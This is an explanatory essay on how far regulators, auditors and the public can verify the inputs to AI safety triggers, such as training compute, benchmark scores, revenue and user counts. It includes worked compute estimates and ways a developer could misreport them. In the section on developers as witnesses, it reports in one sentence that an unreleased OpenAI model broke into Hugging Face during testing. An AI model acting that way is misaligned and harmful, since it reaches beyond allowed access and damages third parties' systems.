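# How far outsiders can check the inputs to AI safety triggers

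## AI safety triggers, the inputs they read and who might check them

An AI safety trigger is a rule that imposes a duty or a safeguard once a stated variable crosses a stated threshold. The duty usually falls on the developer, the company that trains the AI model. The developer may have to notify a regulator, for example, or delay a release until protections are in place. Some triggers are in laws and others are in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which findings about their models call for which safeguards.

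Both kinds of trigger are recent. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. A month later President Biden signed an executive order that set the first government threshold for training compute. President Trump later revoked the order. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

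### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has four parts: an input, a threshold, a person or body that decides whether the input has crossed the threshold, and a consequence. Four kinds of input are in use. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test tasks. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Expert judgment includes everything else, from staff surveys to an executive's reading of mixed evidence.

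The threshold can be a number or a sentence of prose. If it is a number, there is little to argue about once everyone accepts the measurement, but a phrase such as "significantly help" leaves much to the judgment of the person deciding.

### Thresholds in law

The clearest example is in the EU's AI Act, where the input is training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If the presumption stands, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

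A FLOP total measures how much computation was done, not how fast. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. There is no agreed standard for what the total should include, so two people could honestly give different figures for the same model. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns general knowledge from a very large dataset. The AI Act counts cumulatively, including later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

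California's SB 53 uses two inputs, training compute and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Accountants have settled methods for auditing revenue, but no equivalent profession exists for compute. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds are further triggers, and the company chooses their inputs itself.

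Legislators like compute because it is quantifiable, developers can estimate it before training starts, and it costs so much at the frontier that a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. But it is a crude measure of danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubled training budget every nine months, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models that matter. The article recommends using compute as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny. That scrutiny has to rely on some other input.

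### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

That other input is nearly always a claim about what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't intend to release it.

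The Critical threshold for cybersecurity has had the most visible consequences so far. OpenAI says a model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company still planned a broad release, but would open the strongest cyber tools only to a limited group of testers.

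OpenAI first announced that Astra might reach the threshold. It then gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations and concluded that Astra did, so no single score produced that rating. Most frameworks work this way. The threshold describes an ability in words, the developer runs tests that bear on it, and someone at the company judges whether the results show that ability. METR found that xAI and Magic rely much more on quantitative benchmarks than their peers, which ties the decision more closely to the score. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, arguing that they are more flexible.

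Uplift trials matter when a threshold is worded as a comparison. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Testing the model alone cannot establish this, because the threshold concerns what people manage with the model that they would not have managed otherwise. Developers do run uplift trials. Anthropic, for example, used them to assess how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices.

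Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research depends most on judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two ways to meet it. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires three things. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to further acceleration.

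The policy illustrates doubling with a hypothetical normal year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in "effective scale". Doubling the rate packs two such years into one, and since yearly gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain. That is much more than doubling each researcher's output, and Anthropic (2026) revised the text in April partly because readers had confused the two.

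Little in this definition can be measured directly. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI help, and "expect" and "plausible" describe beliefs. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met required assessments "more subjective than we would like." The July revision, still current on Anthropic's policy page in early December, added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools.

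The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, have the final say on Anthropic's risk assessments. On November 10, 2026, the company disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that a document Anthropic had published the day before said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. A third party could therefore test Mythos 5.2 exhaustively and still be unable to confirm or refute the company's decision.

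The consequences are looser than in the legal examples. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of its own AI development, systematic alignment assessments and published reports on all of these. It also lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not commit to taking alone. Until February 2026, its policy had a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor reported that Anthropic had changed to more flexible responses, and quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

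### Regulators, auditors and the public

Three third parties might check what a developer reports, and they start from very different positions.

A regulator can compel developers to cooperate, within the limits of its statute. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines. Developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which obliges them to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework with measurable risk tiers. California's powers are weaker. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but gives no agency a routine right to inspect training records or test a model. Even an inspector with full access to the files needs a definite commitment to compare them with, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025)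 observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what would count as a violation. They scored twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. One of their criticisms was that phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" limit what a regulator can verify.

An auditor here means an outside organisation with private access. It can mostly demand only what its contract or the developer's policy provides for, and the developer has a large say in both. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR examined non-public data on terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published findings. In November 2026, OpenAI admitted four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, as "embedded assessors". *Our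 first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the protocols they work under, which cover on-site access, disputes and publication.

Anthropic's policy guarantees outside review only when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, which is the judgment an outsider would most want to check. Until it decides that a model has crossed, outside review depends on the company's willingness or on a request from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board.

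The public, which here includes journalists, academics and rival companies, can demand almost nothing. It can read what the law or a company's own policy requires the company to publish, and it can experiment with models once they are on sale. SB 53 entitles it to see a large developer's framework, but the developer may redact material, for example to protect trade secrets, if it describes and justifies the redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is also a redacted version of a private document. The checkability of the same input can therefore differ sharply between these three parties. Checkability here means how likely a given third party is to discover, in time, a misstatement large enough to change whether the trigger fires.

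### The developer as witness in its own case

Access matters because, in all of the examples above, the developer measures the variable or commissions the measurement, reports the result, and bears the consequences if the trigger fires. For company thresholds, the developer also writes the definition and makes the decision.

Acting on a safety trigger can set a company back considerably. In August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest frontier run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also made a form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% extra computation. OpenAI acted partly because it had concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level, and partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for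 sharing AI models, during testing. With rivals a few weeks behind, a company would feel such delays and extra computation.

For most trigger inputs, nobody outside the company holds a second set of records to check the company's reports against. Taxpayers also report on themselves, but tax offices can compare the income they declare with separate records from employers and banks.

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had met a serious threshold, though no regulator had forced that conclusion. The announcements are evidence of candour, and a reason not to infer that developers routinely shade their numbers. However, Anthropic had already softened the consequences of crossing, and a threshold is easier to declare when less depends on it. Inputs can also be wrong without bad faith. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the new monitoring because,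 according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. People with much the same private evidence can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

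Companies also change how they define their triggers. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and again in July 2026. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, last published in April 2025, in the same month that it found Astra might be at the Critical level. Both companies gave reasons that may well be sound. Anthropic wrote that its threshold had proven hard to pin down, and OpenAI wrote that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a change log and a justification for each revision, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. Anthropic publishes such a log, so readers can see which words changed. It is harder to tell whether a model would have crossed the threshold under the old wording, because that requires the raw evidence behind each input.

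| Input | Who usually produces it | Raw evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer's engineers | Chip counts, running times and job logs; model size and quantity of training data |
| Benchmark score | The developer's evaluation team, sometimes an outside tester | The test tasks, the exact model version, prompts and tools, full transcripts, grading rules |
| Uplift trial result | The developer or a contractor | The trial plan, participants' records and group assignments, their work, the graders' marks |
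| Expert judgment | Staff, invited specialists or executives | Survey answers, internal measures of progress, forecasts, memos and records of the decision |

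## What it means for an outsider to be able to check an input

Suppose a developer reports a figure just below a threshold when the true figure is above it, so the trigger does not fire when it should. A given third party can check the input if it would discover the false figure in time, from evidence it can get.

The test is whether an outsider would detect a wrong figure, so an input can fail it even if every figure the developer has reported is true. An outsider's agreement with a figure is little evidence that it is right unless the outsider would have disagreed had it been wrong. A regulator who files a number because it seems plausible has not confirmed it, since they would also have filed a false number that seemed equally plausible.

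An error matters here only if it changes whether the duties apply. If duties begin at 10,000 users, a developer with two million users that reports 1.5 million has filed an inaccurate report but faces the same duties. The errors that matter are mostly figures that are too low, because the duties apply only once the threshold is reached.

### Five questions about a check

Whether a third party would find out depends on the answers to five questions:

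- What access does the check need, and does this third party have it?
- How large is the check's error, compared with the distance between the reported figure and the threshold?
- Would the check reveal something the developer left out, as well as something it misstated?
- How soon would the third party know?
- Does the evidence come from a source the developer does not control?

Access is a matter of degree. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor has seen enough to rule out "materially significant deception", which is close to full checkability as defined here. They considered the lowest level the most that current audits achieve, and the top two not yet feasible.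 By their account, then, no auditor in January 2026 could guarantee catching a developer determined to deceive.

The closer a reported figure is to the threshold, the more accurate a check has to be. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 users and a check can be off by up to 30% either way. The European Commission accepts the same margin in developers' own estimates of training compute, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. If the true number is 10,000, the checker's estimate will be between 7,000 and 13,000. If a developer truthfully reports 8,000, the estimate will be between 5,600 and 10,400. An estimate of 9,000 is possible in both cases, so it can't show whether the developer has reached the threshold.

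Even this rough check would expose a developer that reported 3,000 when the true number was 10,000. A true number of 3,000 would produce an estimate of at most 3,900, while 10,000 would produce one of at least 7,000. The two ranges stop overlapping once the reported figure drops below about 5,400 (10,000 × 0.7 ÷ 1.3). The check is therefore dependable for developers far below the threshold but unreliable for those just under it, which is where a developer who wants to avoid the duties has a reason to end up.

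Omissions are harder to catch than misstatements. An auditor can test every entry on a developer's list of products and still miss a product that isn't on it. To find that product, the auditor needs another source, such as a customer's invoice or a tip from an employee. The same problem affects test results. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

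How quickly an outsider needs to be able to check an input depends on what the trigger requires. If it only requires a notification, a regulator who discovers an error in the input a month late has lost a month of oversight. If it requires protection against theft before training starts, someone may steal the model during that month. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

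Evidence can be fully accessible to an outsider without being independent of the developer. A regulator who can read every log file a developer owns is still relying on the developer's own records. Such access is useful, because forging thousands of consistent records is much harder than misreporting one total, and more people would have to know about the forgery. But evidence held by a bank, a customer or a cloud company is better, because the developer would need their cooperation to falsify it.

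### Measurable, transparent, reproducible, relevant

People who favour a particular input often imply that outsiders can check it while praising it for something else. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) list "easily measurable", "externally verifiable" and "risk-tracking" as separate features of training compute, and argue that compute has all three to some degree. Other inputs may have only one of these features.

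An input is measurable if the developer can find its value. User numbers are measurable, but outsiders cannot check them. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published an external study on whether the number of people using a model could help decide if the model poses systemic risk (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*). The brief required a method that "can reasonably easily be checked by model providers", meaning the companies that would report the numbers. The study met this requirement with little trouble, because companies that host a model can easily count its users and probably do so already. But it describes the underlying usage data as very difficult, if not impossible, for third parties to reconstruct.

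Transparency means that the developer publishes the input's value. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Readers learn what the company concluded but see little of the evidence. An earlier draft also required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them.

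The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This discourages lying but does little by itself to make a lie more likely to be discovered. Two other provisions do more to help with discovery. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could in principle compare the two later. The law also bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report violations to the state's Attorney General or to federal authorities. An employee's report can reveal an omission, and it comes from a source the developer does not fully control.

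A measurement is reproducible if repeating it gives the same value. An analyst who runs the same query on the same user database will get the same count every time, but if the query leaves out people who use the model without registering, every repeat will leave them out too. An outsider who repeats the developer's steps on the developer's data can therefore catch random error and carelessness, but not a mistake built into the procedure or the data.

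An input is relevant if its value tracks danger. An estimate of the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe is about as relevant as an input can be, and Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates a better proxy for risk than training compute, though much harder to measure. Yet if a developer put the probability at one in 10,000 and the threshold were one in 1,000, it is hard to think of evidence that would show an outsider that the estimate was ten times too low. The catastrophe has not happened, and two careful experts could differ by more than a factor of ten.

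### Seeing something and being able to prove it

Economists draw a related distinction between what the parties to a contract can observe and what they can verify to a court. It is central to the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s to explain why firms own some assets but rent others or buy their services.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, imagine two firms that sign a contract and then do business together. After signing, each firm's manager invests in the relationship, for instance by working hard to set up a well-functioning firm. Each manager can see the other's investments, but these are "not verifiable (to third parties, such as the courts)", so a contract cannot make payment depend on them. The contract also cannot divide the benefits each manager receives, because these are private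 and do not show up in the firm's accounts. It can settle who owns which assets, and the owner then decides everything the contract leaves open.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates the consequences with a chef on a yacht. At a cost of 100 to himself, the chef can learn a cuisine that one customer, a tycoon, would value at 240. No long-term contract is possible, so the chef's reward depends on bargaining after he has learned it. If the skipper owns the yacht, three people have to agree and each gets a third. The chef would receive 80, less than his cost, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and only two people split the gain. The chef receives 120 and learns the cuisine. The skill is worth more than it costs in both cases, but whether the chef learns it depends on who owns the yacht.

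The lesson applies fairly well to safety triggers. A rule may be clearly written, but if no outsider can establish the value of an input it depends on, the developer, who controls the model, decides in practice whether the rule applies.

The analogy is limited because both managers in these models see everything and only the court does not, whereas a regulator or a member of the public often can't see the input at all. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement is closer to the managers' position, since it may know that a figure is wrong but be unable to show anyone why. Information in the models is also either verifiable or not, while a real check can have a 20% or a 90% chance of catching a given misstatement.

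Klein (2013) recalls in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* that the original theory did not explicitly explain why contracts are incomplete, which Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, among others, saw as a major weakness. That objection does not affect the distinction between observing and proving. Chakravarty and MacLeod (2008) make a point more relevant to triggers. Economic models typically assume that courts enforce obligations on the basis of verifiable events, but as a matter of law they do not. Under SB 53, too, the Attorney General could prove that a developer's published statement was wrong and still have no case, because the ban on false statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. Checkability covers only whether outsiders can discover such an error.

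### Revenue and user counts

Revenue and user numbers are a useful test of the definition because neither requires any knowledge of how AI models work. Both are simple counts that a developer can produce from its own records, but they differ greatly in how easily anyone else could show that the count was wrong.

SB 53's revenue test counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. An accountant auditing that figure can ask customers what they paid and banks what they received. Customers and banks keep these records for their own purposes, and the developer can't quietly edit them. For a company with several billion dollars in revenue, no ordinary accounting dispute would bring the total below $500 million, so the audit's margin of error hardly matters. A developer might also like to report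 low revenue to California, but it usually wants to show investors high revenue, and giving them different figures is risky.

Checks on revenue are weakest at catching omissions. Hart and Moore note that even revenue becomes unverifiable if people can divert it before it reaches the accounts, and a group of companies has more places to put it. An auditor who examines only the developer could miss an affiliate with a complicated ownership structure. So outsiders can check revenue only because of bookkeeping rules, tax authorities and a profession of auditors, all of which took a long time to build.

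The revenue figure is also out of date by design, because SB 53 uses the preceding calendar year. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in February does not become a large developer until the following January, however quickly anyone checks. Revenue is a weak indicator of danger too, and the California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

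User counts come into the EU AI Act through Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. One criterion is the model's reach in the EU's internal market. The Act presumes a high impact once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold. The July 2026 revision of the Act kept both criteria, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Heim and Koessler cite a precedent for user-count triggers outside AI, the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union.

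Checking a user count requires a definition of a user. Röttger and colleagues propose counting people who send more than a certain number of requests to a specific model within a set period, such as a month, but they don't specify the number of requests or the length of the period. For unregistered users, they would count internet addresses, which is less exact because one person may use several. The largest gap involves companies that use a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. A firm that builds a popular app on a model may appear in the developer's logs as one user, even if a million people use the app.

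They also considered whether outsiders could do without the developer's logs, and rejected the two obvious substitutes. Downloads, search traffic and press mentions are easy to track but too loosely related to how much a model is used, and some are easy to manipulate. Surveys fail because people often don't know which model they are talking to, let alone which version, and an authority would have to repeat a large survey every month or so.

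An accountant's methods do not transfer well either. A regulator could contact the businesses on a developer's list to confirm that they are customers, but this wouldn't reveal customers left off the list, and a developer trying to stay below 10,000 would leave some off. Audited revenue partly helps. Dividing a developer's income from business subscriptions by the lowest price it charges gives an upper limit on the number of paying accounts. But that limit may be far above the true number, and it doesn't include free accounts.

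Some of the evidence is outside the developer's control because other companies also offer its models. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its own cloud service. Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering a model to many users report its monthly user count to the authority, which would add up the counts. A developer could not then understate the part of the total that comes from other companies, but the users of its own apps and website would still appear only in its own logs. None of this evidence would be available before a release, because a model has no outside users until then.

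### Checkable by whom

It would be a mistake to call the same user count "checkable" without saying who can check it. The Commission's power to investigate developers took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could ask for the logs behind a reported total, recount them and catch a developer whose summary did not match. But in its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) undertook to keep the data it obtains confidential to protect trade secrets and other business information. A customer in Lisbon has only the public proxies that Röttger and colleagues rejected. The Commission can therefore partly check the count, but the public can hardly check it at all.

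The public can get some assurance about inputs that stay confidential. Investors rely on audited accounts without seeing the ledgers, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report, and everyone else would receive a summary or a redacted version. The public would then rely on the auditor to catch and disclose any misstatement.

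An outsider who relies on an auditor is in a weaker position than one who checks the figure directly, because the auditor may lack access to the decisive records, depend on the developer for future work, or find a problem but have no right to publish it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers and would impose a waiting period on people who move between the two. Both measures make it more likely that an auditor who finds a misstatement will report it, but a reader of the redacted version still cannot tell whether the auditor missed any.

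## Confirming a declared amount of training compute

Training compute is easier to check than a user count. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a large run leaves traces in chip logs, the finished model, electricity meters and, if the developer rents its chips, a cloud company's bills. An outsider can work out the total from either the hardware used or the size of the model and its training data. These checks assume that the developer has declared the run, since finding undeclared runs takes different methods.

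### Two routes to the same total

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform, according to its maker. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average. Chips fall short of this peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. In a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training at 20% to 60%.

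The parameter method needs no information about chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Training then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total of about six operations per parameter per token applies to dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the calculation should count only the active ones. If a model had a trillion parameters but used 50 billion per token, an outsider who knew only the total would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 20.

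Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test case because Meta published the inputs to both formulas. It reported about 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, at roughly 40% utilisation. The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so the hardware method gives:

30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

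The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware method's result is 16% higher than the short formula's. Part of the difference arises because the short formula leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. A more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues cite gives 4.06 × 10^25. The rest could easily come from rounding in the utilisation figure, because the hardware method would also give about 4.06 × 10^25 if utilisation were 37% instead of 40%.

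Meta's figures also fit what else is known about the run. It used up to 16,384 chips, which would have taken 78 days of continuous use to reach 30.84 million chip-hours. Large training runs usually last two to four months. Meta supplied all the numbers, so their agreement isn't proof, but an invented number would have had to fit the others.

The 16% difference does not affect whether either trigger applies, because both results are roughly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than half of California's 10^26.

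### A declaration of 8 × 10^24

Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the EU threshold. If that figure could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true total is between 4 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could fall on either side of the threshold.

An error of that size can occur without dishonesty. Erben and colleagues cite research in which the hardware and parameter methods usually agreed but could differ by up to a factor of two. One possible cause is the number format, since moving from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles an H100's peak speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a regulator who assumed 16-bit arithmetic for an 8-bit run would calculate about half the true total.

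The Commission's rules allow a smaller error, of up to 30% of the figure the developer reports. A developer could therefore declare 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The declared figure would have to be below about 7.7 × 10^24 to rule out a crossing with the permitted error, and below 5 × 10^24 to rule one out with a twofold error.

### Comparing the two estimates

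Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them. For 23 models with enough published detail, they found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would apply the threshold to the mean of the two results. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, but the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, below it.

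The study treats a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. This test is too loose for a model near the threshold. A developer whose model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP could report this correctly by the hardware method but falsify the token count so that the parameter method gave 4 × 10^24. The two estimates would differ only fivefold, and their geometric mean would be 8.9 × 10^24, too low to set off the trigger. Honest estimates seldom differ by more than a factor of two, so a regulator would do better to start asking questions when the gap exceeds that. The Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and it can demand the numbers behind both formulas.

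A developer that falsifies both estimates consistently would pass at any setting. For example, a company with a model identical to Llama 3.1 405B could declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP by claiming 3.3 trillion training tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, and 5.6 million chip-hours instead of 30.84 million. Both formulas would then give 8 × 10^24, a closer match than Meta's real figures produce. Erben and colleagues concede that their comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies all the inputs. It can catch careless errors, such as leaving a whole phase of training out of one estimate.

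A regulator could also compare the finished model's performance with its declared compute. Average performance across many tasks rises fairly predictably with training compute, so a model supposedly trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would stand out if it did as well as one trained on 15.6 trillion. But an honest developer's model would also stand out if the company had found better data or a more efficient algorithm. Performance can therefore help a regulator decide whom to investigate, but it can't show that anyone lied.

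### Electricity and cloud bills

To catch consistent fraud, a checker needs evidence from outside the company. Electricity records are one source, because chips use power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip-hours would take up to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, while 5.6 million would take at most 3.9. A meter reading of 20 gigawatt-hours for the run would therefore expose a declaration of 5.6 million chip-hours as false.

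The AI Act already requires a developer's technical documentation to include the model's energy consumption, but an estimate is enough. A developer that makes the estimate itself could falsify it along with its other figures. A utility's meter is independent, but it usually covers a whole data centre, including any other work done there. More detailed reporting may take a while. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed energy reporting among the subjects to leave aside that year.

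Cloud companies that rent chips to developers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have better evidence because their billing records list which chips each customer used and for how long. A customer that uses tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for weeks is almost certainly doing a large training run. The chip-hours also set a ceiling on the run's compute, since utilisation cannot exceed 100%. For 30.84 million H100-hours, the ceiling is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the usual utilisation of 20% to 60% gives between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Even the low end of that range contradicts a declaration of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, provided that all the hours went into the declared model.

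The developer can reply that they did not, and the reply is plausible. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at three companies for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. They estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which had disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. (These are shares of money. The shares of operations are probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently.)

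The dishonest company in the example would claim that 5.6 million of its 30.84 million chip-hours, or 18%, went into the final run. That share is within the range that Denain and Wu found, so a total bill can't show whether the claim is true. A regulator would need records of which jobs trained which model.

Cloud records are valuable mainly because another company keeps them. This protection largely disappears when a developer uses its own hardware. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Meta has bought hundreds of thousands of chips for itself. In such a firm, any bill for compute is at most an internal transfer between departments, and the managers who report the training compute also control the records needed to check it. Outside suppliers can still confirm how many chips the firm bought and how much electricity it used, but not how it divided them between models.

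Some suppliers are only partly independent of the developer. Amazon supplies computing power to Anthropic and is also a major investor in it. Amazon has its own accounts and legal exposure, but it gains if Anthropic does well. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax relies entirely on cloud services for its R&D, so outside companies hold records of all the computing it uses for that work. A regulator would still have to find every supplier, because a developer can split its work between several.

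Getting the records is more a legal problem than a technical one. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm their usage. An honest developer just below the threshold would have good reason to ask, since it would otherwise have trouble showing that its declaration was accurate.

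The duty to notify usually begins before any of these outside records exist. The study estimates that developers can be sure of exceeding the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run starts. At that point a regulator can check only the plan. Meter readings and bills build up over the following months, and the regulator can use them to check whether the developer kept to the plan.

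### What belongs in the total

Besides quantities, the two sides can disagree about which computation to include. In 2024 this hardly mattered for most models, because pre-training dominated the total. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, added only about 1%. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning. Erben and colleagues write that they probably would not have foreseen this shift a year earlier.

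Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and adjusts its parameters. The attempts can take far more computation than the adjustments. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in its practice games, roughly 540 times the 10^11 it used to learn from that move. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games depended on the program's current ability and fed directly into its training. A checker who applied the parameter formula only to the moves the program learned from would miss nearly all of this computation.

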